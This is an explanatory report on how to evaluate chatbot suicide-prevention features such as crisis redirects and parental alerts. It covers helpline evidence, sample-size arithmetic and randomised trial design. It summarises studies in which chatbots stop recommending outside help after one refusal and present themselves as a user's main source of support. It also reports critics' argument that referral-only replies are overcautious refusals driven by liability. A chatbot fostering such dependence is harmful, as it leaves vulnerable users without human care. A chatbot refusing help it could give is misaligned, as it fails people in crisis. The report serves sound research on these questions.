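Several checks support a connection with 988. The result held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the forecast. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England had no similar change. However, in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, a researcher who was not involved says that states with high uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Another doubt is that deaths were also down 10.6% in states with low uptake, so either a small increase in calls had a very large effect or much of the national fall had another cause.

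*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) found no detectable effect on suicide deaths when states answered more hotline calls. Before 988, some states failed to answer many of their own calls, and the new system raised answer rates most in those states. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in suicide deaths there with the change in states that had left a smaller share of calls unanswered. Deaths did not fall any further in the states where answer rates improved most. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run.

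The two studies could both be right. If an easy-to-remember number helped every state equally, deaths would fall below Patel's forecast, but the benefit would cancel out in a comparison between states. Patel's result also covers only younger people, and a call that went unanswered in its own state could still reach a counsellor in another. Hansen and colleagues have the stronger design for the narrower question of whether extra answering capacity saves lives, because they sorted states by a gap that existed before the launch, not by how much people used the line afterwards.

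Neither study followed individual callers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) notes that the call centres also lack meaningful data on what happens to callers' mental health. A redirect that leads to more calls will probably ease some people's distress that day, but nobody can yet estimate how many lives those calls save.

### Whether people contact the helpline they see

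There is less evidence on this earlier step. Insel knows of only one study of uptake, by Koko, the nonprofit whose safety plan Claude's banner may link to. About a third of users said they would follow through, but the study did not verify how many contacted a crisis service, and Insel thinks the share is probably far lower.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. Even if all 53 were a random sample of people who had seen a referral, the sample would be too small to rule out a true contact rate of up to about 5.5%. But they were volunteers recruited through a mental-health charity, and only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal.

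Studies shouldn't count only helpline calls. In the same survey, 60% of respondents used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, sought professional care or talked to a friend or relative after the chat, all of which are known to help in a crisis.

Results from search engines are more encouraging. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, researchers showed ads to people searching for suicide-related terms. Many people called the national hotline from the page the ads linked to, even though the search page probably already had a hotline banner. The Dutch trial is also encouraging, since about a third of each group used the helpline link. But those participants had already come to a suicide prevention website, and someone who has opened a chatbot to talk may be less willing to switch to a stranger on the phone.

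### Why silence in chat logs is hard to read

Suppose a company randomly withholds a redirect from some users and finds that those who saw it write about suicide less often in the following month. They may have recovered. But some may still have suicidal thoughts and have learned not to mention them, or have moved to another chatbot that doesn't interrupt, and some may have come to harm.

*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) used search logs from Bing and Google, which could not show whether someone who stopped searching had recovered or died. People whose first search expressed a wish to kill themselves were less likely to search for suicide methods over the next seven days. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have been satisfied with what they had found, or may already have harmed themselves. The study found no sign that helpline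 notices did harm, and no detectable effect on later searches.

The table gives invented figures for groups of 1,000 users, all of whom had written about suicide a month earlier.

| A month later | No redirect | Redirect, and some recover | Redirect, and some go silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have suicidal thoughts | 500 | 375 | 500 |
| Write about them to the chatbot | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The company's logs contain only the bottom row, where the redirect appears to cut suicidal thoughts by a quarter in both cases. A survey would supply the top row. It should go to everyone in both groups by email or text message, so that it also reaches people who have stopped using the product. It should ask whether people have had suicidal thoughts, whether they have kept them from the chatbot, and whether they have discussed them with a different one. The answers would help show whether people who stopped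 mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot had recovered, were hiding the thoughts, or were using another chatbot instead. People who are in hospital or have died can't reply, so the study also has to be linked to health and death records.

### Unwanted effects

Silence is one of several ways a protection feature can leave people worse off. Evaluators should measure these effects as deliberately as the benefits, and in both groups.

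Some users feel dismissed by safety responses. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of chatbot refusals, one user felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, and a clinician warned that a bare crisis number can feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". One respondent to a survey by Ajmani and colleagues grew frustrated with a chatbot that kept recommending a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that such rejections could raise the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but we can't tell from these accounts how often it happens. A survey could ask whether the response made people feel cared for or dismissed, and whether they would confide in a chatbot or anyone else next time.

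False alarms matter more for alerts than for banners, because a notice to a parent can't be taken back. Evaluators should therefore report how many people received each feature without needing it, and ask some of them what happened next.

A redirect can also lead indirectly to an unwanted visit from the police or an ambulance. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 491 calls to the US lifeline from people at imminent risk. In about a quarter of these calls, emergency services were sent without the caller's cooperation. These were the most dangerous calls, and such interventions are rare among callers as a whole, but fear of them still keeps people away from the lifeline. One user in *Beyond the Single Turn* became wary of 988 after it checked their location. Some unwanted visits save lives, so researchers should count them separately and ask the person about the visit later, rather than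 treat every visit as a failure.

Alerts can cause harm because the person who receives one may be part of the problem. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to a chatbot after something distressing in a relationship. One woman was having trouble with her boyfriend, who was her only support. Another respondent was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to family or friends. These respondents were adults, but a teenager in the same position could face questions from a parent that she isn't ready to answer, even if the alert reveals nothing from the chat.

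To measure conflict at home, evaluators could question the teenager and the parent separately a few weeks after an alert. They would have to ask the same questions in families where an alert would have gone out but didn't, because families argue during a crisis even without an alert.

### The dispute over referral-only responses

Some critics think templated referrals mainly protect the company. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some chatbots refuse to do more than recommend a hotline because developers fear being held responsible for what happens next. A teenager opening up for the first time might take a templated reply as a sign not to try again. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to behave more like trained community helpers, such as teachers or religious leaders, who ask about the danger,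 stay with the person and work out a next step together. Several of the paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide prevention training.

The legal scholar Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh go further in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They predict that the threat of lawsuits will lead companies to recommend 988 at any mention of distress, or to end conversations altogether, and that people will move to places with less oversight. They suggest shielding companies from some liability. But the cases that prompted the new laws involved chatbots that kept talking, and a shield would also weaken companies' incentive to prevent that. Neither article offers data on whether users come to less harm when a chatbot stays in the conversation.

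There is some evidence that a model can become less likely to invite users to say more as their suicide risk increases. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. The therapists rated 829 replies. Nearly all were sympathetic, but only 14% invited the client to say more. When the client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh turn. The study covers one model and no real users, so it doesn't show how this decline affects people at risk.

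More recent chatbots often offer to keep talking when a suicidal user turns down outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help. All 17 recommended help at first. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals out of a possible 10, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal.

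One argument for redirecting users to outside help is that the sooner a chatbot stopped doing so, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models). An isolated person may welcome that, but a chatbot can't visit, and it may make serious mistakes. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner. If that continues, too little referral could become a bigger problem than too much.

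Redirects are also cheap and reach many people. More than a million ChatGPT users are estimated to show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If redirects led only 1% of them to contact a helpline, more than 10,000 people would do so each week. Some users are grateful later, including one in *Beyond the Single Turn* who concluded that ChatGPT had been right to recommend help. Even Ajmani and colleagues, who doubt that referral alone works, would keep referral as one option among several.

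A chatbot can recommend a helpline and continue the conversation, so the better question is probably how it should refer people. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. A trained helper would ask this early on, and a company could test whether having its chatbot ask leads more people to call a helpline.

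A related debate concerns reminders that a chatbot is not human. California's law on companion chatbots requires one at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Supporters hope that reminders will discourage people from depending on a machine, and Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to be open about their limits and to explain that trained people are more reliable. But many users choose a chatbot because it isn't a person. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% feared being judged by other people and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. These users already know they aren't talking to a person, and during a crisis a reminder might sound like a rejection. A survey could measure whether reminders lead people towards human company or leave them feeling more alone.

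### A minimal set of outcomes

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find an effect by chance. If a feature has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. A company could then publish that result and leave out the others. Evaluators should therefore choose a few outcomes before they see any data, and state when and how they will measure them.

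For a crisis redirect, the main outcome could be verified contact with a helpline or other crisis service within seven days. This is close enough to the redirect to show an effect, and it is much better evidence than a tap on the redirect. The harm outcome could be emergency treatment for self-harm or death by suicide within 90 days. Most studies will have too few cases to detect a reduction, but they should report the number anyway, because an increase could be a reason to stop.

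The survey measure could be a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, sent to both groups after 30 days. The same survey can ask about feeling dismissed, holding back and unwanted visits, as long as the evaluators list those questions in advance and publish all the answers. If helpline contacts rise but suicidal thoughts do not fall, the company can say that its redirect gets people to a helpline, but not yet that it makes them safer.

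For a parental alert, a better main outcome would be whether the parent and teenager talked about the teenager's safety within a day. Researchers would then need to ask both of them in the survey how that conversation went.

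## How many users a study needs when the harm is rare

Even a perfectly randomised study of a crisis redirect can miss a real reduction in deaths. Suppose 14 people die in the group without the redirect and 12 in the group with it. The redirect may have saved two lives, or the groups may have differed by chance. The number of users needed to distinguish these possibilities depends on how common the harm is and how much of it the feature prevents. Evaluators can calculate this number before the study starts.

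### The formula

For an outcome that either happens to a person or doesn't, Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size. With the usual settings, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

- n is the number of users in each group, so the whole study needs twice as many.
- p1 is the share of users who come to harm during the study without the feature, and p2 is the share who do with it.
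- p1(1−p1) and p2(1−p2) are the variances, which measure how much chance affects the results in each group.
- 1.96 limits false positives. If the feature does nothing, the study has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect.
- 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, at 80%.

The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) reports a US suicide rate of 14.4 per 100,000 people for 2024. Rounding to 14 gives a p1 of 0.00014. If a feature prevented a tenth of these deaths, p2 would be 0.000126, and n would be 7.84 × 0.000266 ÷ 0.000014², or about 10.6 million people per group. The study would have to follow more than 21 million people for a year. About 1,490 people would die by suicide in the group without the feature and 1,340 in the group with it.

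A study of people at higher risk needs far fewer participants. If 5% of them would attempt suicide during the study without the feature, and the feature prevents a tenth of those attempts, n is about 28,000.

The table adds two real groups from *Association of Suicide and Other Mortality With Emergency Department Presentation* (Goldman-Mellor, Olfson and colleagues, 2019), which followed patients for a year after visits to California emergency departments.

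| Group and outcome | Risk without the feature | Reduction to detect | Users per group | Harms expected without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, death within a year | 14 per 100,000 | 10% | 10.6 million | 1,490 |
| Emergency patients with suicidal thoughts, death within a year | 385 per 100,000 | 10% | 385,000 | 1,480 |
| Emergency patients who had self-harmed, death within a year | 693 per 100,000 | 10% | 214,000 | 1,480 |
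| High-risk group, attempt | 5% | 10% | 28,000 | 1,420 |
| High-risk group, attempt | 5% | 25% | 4,200 | 210 |

The last column is nearly the same in every row with a 10% reduction. A study needs to record a certain number of harms, and the level of risk determines how many users that takes.

Published estimates are of a similar size. *Chain of care for patients who have attempted suicide* cites a calculation by Gunnell and Frankel that a study would need almost 45,000 people to show a 15% fall in suicides among people who had already made an attempt. They assumed that 2.8% of this group would otherwise die by suicide, and the formula gives nearly the same answer. REACH VET, a US Veterans Health Administration programme, offers extra care to the patients an algorithm ranks at highest risk. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) estimated in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*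 that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months. They had about 247,000 observations for that period. At the suicide rate in their data, the formula gives about 870,000 for a simple comparison of two equal groups. Their design compared changes over time in groups of unequal size, which probably explains at least part of the difference between the two estimates.

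A study needs fewer people if it looks only for large effects. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the plan for a trial among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, explains that health systems were unlikely to adopt the outreach unless it cut attempts by a quarter. The researchers therefore aimed for 6,500 patients per group. The finished trial, with 18,882 people, was the largest of eight studies reviewed in *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies*, five of which had fewer than 300. A study with 150 people per group and a 5% risk of an attempt has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the treatment prevents every attempt.

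A 25% threshold makes sense for outreach, which takes up staff time. A banner costs almost nothing to show, so a reduction of 5% or even 2% would be worthwhile, but effects that small are the hardest to detect.

### Dilution

A redirect can help only the people who trigger it. Suppose that a fifth of the suicides among a product's users occur among those who trigger the redirect, and that it prevents a tenth of these. It then prevents only 2% of suicides across all users. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, detecting a 2% reduction takes about 25 times as many users as detecting a 10% reduction, or 277 million per group instead of 10.6 million.

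A better analysis compares the users who triggered the redirect with those in the comparison group who would have triggered it. To identify these comparison users, the company needs trigger logging, a record of when the redirect would have fired for them. The next table shows the difference this makes if 1% of users trigger the redirect within a year.

| | All users | Only users who triggered it or would have |
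|---|---|---|
| Users per group | 53 million | 530,000 |
| Deaths without the redirect | 7,430 | 1,490 |
| Deaths with the redirect | 7,280 | 1,340 |
| Difference | 150 | 150 |
| Typical size of a difference due to chance | 121 | 53 |
| Power | 23% | 80% |

The redirect saves the same 150 lives in both columns. But the "all users" column also includes almost 6,000 deaths in each group that the redirect could not have prevented, and chance variation in that number can easily hide the effect.

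How much the narrower analysis helps depends on the outcome being measured. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Airbnb, gives a rule of thumb for online experiments: if 5% of users trigger a feature, analysing only those users reduces the variance of the estimate about 20-fold. By that rule, a 1% trigger rate should give a 100-fold reduction, but in the example above the number of users needed falls only about fivefold, from 277 million to 53 million per group. Users who come to no harm add almost no noise to a count of deaths, so leaving them out gains little. The improvement comes from leaving out the four-fifths of deaths that occur among users who never trigger the redirect.

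Comparing people who saw the redirect with everyone in the other group would bring back the selection problem. In both groups, evaluators should also count every harm after a user's first trigger, including harm on days when the user wrote nothing worrying, because someone could see a redirect on Monday and come to harm on Thursday without opening the app again. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this way of counting as the more widely used approach in online experiments. Counting should start at the first trigger because the redirect may change what people write afterwards.

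A company can still report the effect across all its users by multiplying the effect among triggered users by the share who trigger. In the example, 28 fewer deaths per 100,000 triggered users is 0.28 fewer per 100,000 users overall, or 2% of 14.

### What a null result means

Researchers call a result null when chance could explain the difference between two groups. Companies and journalists may then report that the feature had no effect. Readers can judge whether that is fair from the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

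Two hypothetical studies test a redirect among people with a 5% risk of attempting suicide. The smaller study has 2,000 people per group, with 100 attempts without the redirect and 96 with it. Its confidence interval runs from 27% fewer attempts to 26% more. The larger study has 200,000 people per group, with 10,000 attempts without the redirect and 9,960 with it. Its interval runs from 3% fewer attempts to 2% more.

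Both results are null, but the smaller study is compatible with the redirect preventing a quarter of attempts or causing a similar number. The larger study rules out a 10% reduction, so a company that had hoped for one should try something else. A small benefit could still be valuable in a product with many users. Among 1.8 million people with a 5% risk, a 3% reduction would mean 2,700 fewer attempts.

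The veterans' study is closer to the smaller example. Dent and colleagues estimated that the programme multiplied the suicide rate by 0.92 over 24 months, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The programme could have reduced suicides by almost a third or increased them by almost a quarter.

To conclude that a feature has no meaningful effect, evaluators can use an equivalence test, one of the methods Halsey (2025) recommends in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. Before the study, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 5% change in attempts. If the whole confidence interval lies between a 5% decrease and a 5% increase, they can say that any effect is too small to matter. Only the larger study would pass this test. Calculating a study's power after seeing its results is no substitute because it adds almost nothing to the results themselves, as Gan explains.

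People can argue about a null result for years. A trial of lithium among 519 US veterans stopped early because suicide-related events were about as common with lithium as with a placebo. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* argues that the trial was inconclusive, partly because treatment was brief and patients at relatively high risk were excluded. The objection is reasonable, but an inconclusive trial doesn't support lithium either. AI companies could keep defending a feature this way after every disappointing study, which is another reason to agree beforehand on the smallest effect that matters.

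Small studies can also exaggerate the benefits they find. With 2,000 people per group and a 5% risk, only a reduction of about a quarter or more would be statistically significant. If the true reduction were 10%, any significant reduction the study found would be more than twice the true one.

### Ways to count more harms

The easiest way to make a study more powerful is to choose a more common outcome. The CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* lists 48,824 US suicides in 2024 and an estimated 2.2 million adults who attempted suicide, or about 45 for every death. A study of attempts in the general population would therefore need roughly 240,000 people per group, rather than the 10.6 million needed to study deaths.

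A feature may affect suicide attempts and deaths differently. People who die by suicide are more often older and male than those who survive an attempt, and an earlier evaluation linked the veterans' programme to fewer attempts but not to fewer deaths. A redirect that persuades more people to seek treatment could also increase the number of attempts in hospital records while the real number falls.

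Companies could also pool their results. Three companies, each with 10,000 at-risk users per group, would have enough to detect a 10% fall in suicide attempts, from 5% of users to 4.5%. Each company should compare its own two groups before the results are combined, because risk may differ between companies' users. The companies would also have to agree on outcomes and follow-up periods in advance. *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, which combined trials of apps and online programmes, found that differences in how the trials measured outcomes limited its conclusions.

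Pooling has drawbacks even if everyone cooperates. The average effect of three different redirects may not be close to the effect of any one of them. Someone who uses two chatbots might also see a redirect in one while being in the comparison group for the other, which would make the redirects look less effective. If companies can withdraw after seeing their own results, those with bad results may do so.

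Longer follow-up gives more time for harms to occur, so if the effect of a redirect lasted, following people for two years instead of one would roughly halve the number of users needed. But a banner that someone saw for ten seconds may not affect them for long. If it reduces deaths by 10% for six months and then has no effect, the reduction over a full year is only 5%, and the study would need about twice as many users as one that stopped at six months. The deaths in the second six months dilute the effect, just as deaths among people who never triggered the redirect do.

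Longer studies also lose more people. Dent and colleagues had about 266,000 observations at six months but 178,000 at 24 months, partly because their death records ended before some patients could complete two years. The number of suicides rose only from 566 to 904, even though the follow-up was four times as long. In an AI product, the model would probably change several times during a two-year study, and the comparison group would have to go without a possibly useful feature for longer.

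### Which products have enough users

ChatGPT has enough users, at least for a study of suicide attempts. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI's 0.15% estimate from 2025 still holds, about 1.8 million of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Randomly splitting one week's at-risk users into two groups would put about 900,000 in each, more than 30 times the 28,000 in the example. Groups of that size could also detect a 10% fall in deaths if at least 165 in 100,000 of these users would otherwise die by suicide within a year. That death rate is less than half the rate among the Californian emergency patients with suicidal thoughts.

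But these users live all over the world, and researchers could include only those whose hospital or death records they can access. If that were a tenth of users, each group would have 90,000 people. That is still more than enough to study attempts, but to study deaths the company would have to recruit for much longer than a week.

Gemini is probably large enough too. *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that milestone in August. If 0.15% of its monthly users were at similar risk, that would be 1.5 million people.

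Alerts reach fewer people than redirects because only linked accounts can trigger them. If 1% of linked teenagers triggered an alert within a year, and 5% of those would attempt suicide without the alert, a study would need about 5.7 million linked teenagers to detect a 10% reduction in attempts.

Most smaller products couldn't do this alone. At a rate of 0.15%, a chatbot with a million weekly users would have 1,500 at-risk users a week. Finding enough of them for a study of attempts would take 38 weeks, even if they were different people every week. A mental-health app with 100,000 users might have a higher share at risk, but even 4% would be only 4,000 people. With 2,000 in each group, a study could reliably detect a fall in attempts only of about 35% or more. The same study could detect a rise in helpline contacts from 10% to 13%.

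## Randomised experiments on protection features

Even a very large study can mislead if the people who get a feature differ from those who don't. Random assignment prevents this. If a company randomly chooses which users see a crisis redirect, both groups should contain about the same share of people with past suicide attempts, violent partners or good friends, even if the company has no data on these things. If the groups' outcomes later differ by more than chance can explain, the redirect is the likely cause.

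### How the experiment works

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether its crisis redirect leads people to contact a helpline. The experiment has four steps.

1. The company decides who is eligible before anyone enters. It might include adults in countries where a partner helpline can count contacts. It also specifies which version of the classifier it will use, and which threshold.
2. It assigns each user to a group at random, and the user stays in that group throughout. One group gets the redirect. The other is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not get the feature, or gets it later.
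3. It runs the classifier on both groups, with trigger logging for the holdout.
4. It compares outcomes by assignment, whether or not people read the redirect. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect.

In the invented results below, 20,000 people in each group triggered the redirect or would have done so.

| | People | Contacted a helpline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
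| Assigned the redirect | 20,000 | 2,400 | 12% |
| Assigned it and read it | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Assigned it and did not read it | 14,000 | 900 | 6% |

The redirect led 400 more people to contact a helpline, an effect of 2 percentage points. A company that compared only the readers with the holdout would overstate the effect, reporting 15 points, because people who stop to read about a helpline are often already inclined to call, and the holdout contains such people too.

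Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used this design in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, a study of Koko, then a for-profit company with an anonymous peer-support app. The app assigned people to groups when they opened an account, with a tool that Koko normally used to test things like its colour scheme. Of 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017, the analysis included only the 1,580 who went on to write a post that Koko's classifiers or moderators flagged as a crisis.

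Leaving out the other 37,870 people did not bias the result, because the app treated both groups identically until someone's first flagged post. As expected, Koko flagged similar shares of the two groups, 3.95% and 4.06%. If the shares had been 4% and 5%, something would have been wrong with the assignment or the logging.

This shortcut fails when people know about a feature in advance. A teenager who knows that her parents may receive an alert might never write the message that would trigger it. A study of alerts therefore has to compare all the linked accounts in each group, including those that never trigger an alert.

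### Assigning users instead of messages

Randomising each message that triggers the redirect makes it hard to measure the effect on harm, because someone in crisis may send many such messages. If each had an even chance of producing a redirect, a person who sent five would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once, leaving almost no one who never saw it for comparison. If that person later went to hospital, researchers could not assign the visit to the messages with a redirect or to those without.

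Messages from the same person tend to resemble each other, so ten messages from each of 1,000 people are much weaker evidence than one message from each of 10,000. Treating all the messages as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

A feature can also change how many messages people write. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt on Twitter that asked people to reconsider a reply when a classifier rated it as offensive. The group that received prompts wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for a prompt, compared with 226,095 in a comparison group of almost exactly the same size. An analysis that only tracked what happened to each qualifying reply would have missed this difference.

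Randomising individual sessions can be enough when the outcome occurs within minutes, such as whether a teenager stops using the product after a break reminder, but it can't show whether reminders change the teenager's habits.

Accounts don't always correspond to people. If a couple share an account, the person who writes about suicide may not be the one whose hospital visit appears in the records. Someone with separate accounts for work and home may end up in both groups. A company can assign linked accounts to the same group, but it won't know about every link.

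People who use several chatbots also dilute the effect, as with pooled studies. If the redirects are equally effective, the size of the dilution is easy to calculate:

measured effect = true effect × (share of the feature group who see a redirect − share of the holdout who see one)

If everyone in the feature group and 20% of the holdout see a redirect, the study will measure only 80% of the true effect, so it will need about 1.56 times as many people to detect the effect.

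Software errors can also give the comparison group access to the feature being tested. In *A Digital Intervention Addressing Alcohol Use Problems (the “Daybreak” Program)*, an Australian trial, a programming mistake let 48 people in the comparison group, or 11.9%, use the online coaching that the trial was testing. The researchers couldn't tell whether others had found the coaching and ignored it, and they cut the follow-up from six months to three.

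It is safer to keep everyone in their original group than to drop people who shared an account or switched products, even though this dilutes the measured effect. If an irritating redirect drives some people to another chatbot and evaluators drop them, the people who remain are no longer comparable with the holdout.

### Trials that tried to increase helpline use

Both groups in the Koko trial saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem, so the trial did not test whether showing a helpline is better than showing nothing. The app then asked the treatment group how likely they were to use one of the services. The 21.8% who answered "very likely" carried on as usual. The app asked the others what was putting them off and offered a few sentences about each reason. For instance, people who feared that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than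 one case in a hundred.

About five hours later, Koko asked everyone in both groups whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List and exchange | List only |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as in crisis | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 |
| Said they had used a service | 159 | 130 |
| Share of those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Share of everyone flagged | 20.5% | 16.1% |

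The last row counts everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service. On that basis, the exchange raised use by about 4 percentage points, compared with 9 among those who answered. The paper gives the ratio of the two shares in the last row as 1.20, but it should be 1.27.

The biggest weakness is that 58.7% of people didn't answer. The effect would disappear if, among those people, 40% of the comparison group had used a service but only 33% of the treatment group had. Jaroszewski and colleagues found nearly the same effect when they estimated the missing answers statistically. However, those estimates can't correct for differences the app didn't record, and it recorded very little about its users.

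The outcome was also self-reported. Only the treatment group had had a conversation about using the services, so they may have felt more pressure to say they had used them. Another sign that the answers were unreliable is that 40.7% of people who told Koko it had flagged them by mistake still reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had denied a real crisis. Some may also have said yes after only opening a link.

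The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention tried a similar exchange in late 2022 with visitors who had taken its online test for suicidal thoughts. In this trial, mentioned earlier, the message changed people's stated intentions but not their use of the helpline link. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, 2024) reports that the trial included 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to contact the helpline. Both groups chose their main reason for being unlikely to make contact from a list. One group then saw a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other saw the helpline's standard advice.

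In the trial's protocol, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) assumed, based on Koko's results, that 49% of the first group and 39% of the second would contact the helpline. In the trial, 33.1% and 35.7% used the link. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points lower to 4 points higher in the first group, so a gain as large as Koko's is unlikely.

The Dutch researchers recorded whether people pressed a button, which is more reliable than asking them later. But the helpline is anonymous, so they could not tell whether those who pressed it went on to talk to anyone, or whether those who left called the next day. Of the group with the tailored message, 39.5% left before the end, compared with 34.2% of the other group. An analysis that filled in the missing results led to the same conclusion.

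The two trials may have had different results because Koko asked only the treatment group what was putting them off, while everyone in the Dutch trial got that question. If the question prompts people to act, or to say that they acted, it would produce a difference between groups in the first trial but not in the second. Koko's data are consistent with this, because people who read more of the explanations were no more likely to report using a service. A company could test this by comparing three groups: one that sees only the list of services, one that also gets the question, and one that gets the list, the question and the explanations.

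Two of the Koko researchers later helped adapt the exchange for people who were reporting their suicidal thoughts several times a day. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-week usability study of the adapted version with 74 adults and no comparison group. ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and responded to it 87% of the time. In 165 follow-up surveys, sent an hour after each response, nobody reported using a crisis service.

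That result doesn't prove the tool is useless. No more than 35 people answered those surveys, so the true share who would use a service within an hour could be as high as 8%. The participants also had a low opinion of crisis lines. Those who had called one before rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. But the study illustrates how little engagement can reveal, since a company that tracked only whether people responded to ResourceBot would have considered it a success.

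Before-and-after studies can overstate a feature's benefit just as much. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, found that people felt less hopeless after completing either of two short Koko courses than they had a few minutes earlier. The study had no comparison group, and its results excluded everyone who quit partway. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, then tested a single-session exercise on social media in a randomised trial, so this stronger design is feasible in this setting.

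### Prompts on Twitter and TikTok

The Twitter experiment was far larger than any of these, with 219,052 participants. It ran for six weeks from February 2021. Twitter assigned each person to a group when they first tried to post a reply that its classifier rated as offensive. Half saw a prompt that let them edit the reply, delete it or post it anyway, while the other half posted without a prompt.

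In Twitter's experiment, people in the prompted group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the comparison group, a fall of 6.4%. The effect would have looked much larger without a comparison group, because people deleted 9% of the replies that led to a prompt and revised another 22%, almost a third in total. But Twitter showed nobody more than two prompts a day, so many offensive replies went out without one, and some of the revised replies were probably still offensive. OpenAI's break-reminder figure has no comparison group, so it could overstate the effect in the same way.

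The prompt did not make people post less overall, which suggests it didn't drive them away. But they became more likely to post their original reply with each additional prompt they saw, so a permanent feature might have a smaller effect than the one measured over six weeks.

Katsaros and colleagues used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies. If someone changed a word to get below the threshold, that would count as an improvement, even if the new reply was just as hurtful. Similarly, a chatbot user could learn to describe suicidal thoughts without triggering the banner.

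TikTok tested a screen-time prompt that appeared by default after teenagers had spent 60 minutes on the app. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), their average use fell from around 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt to about 107 minutes with it, a drop of 1.4%. The test became public because the office of Kentucky's attorney general mistakenly filed unredacted versions of its complaint against the company in October 2024, according to KEYT. A judge later sealed the complaint.

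ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes the test only as an experiment, so it is unclear whether TikTok compared randomly assigned groups. If it did, the figures are stronger evidence that the prompt does very little. If it measured the same teenagers before and after the prompt, a change this small could easily have come from something else, such as the time of year.

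The complaint alleges that TikTok's first measure of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that reducing screen time was not one of its measures. It also alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. TikTok said it stood by its efforts to protect young people. Whatever the court decides, the claims show why outsiders need to know which outcome a company chose to measure and when it made that choice.

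### No public trial inside an AI chatbot

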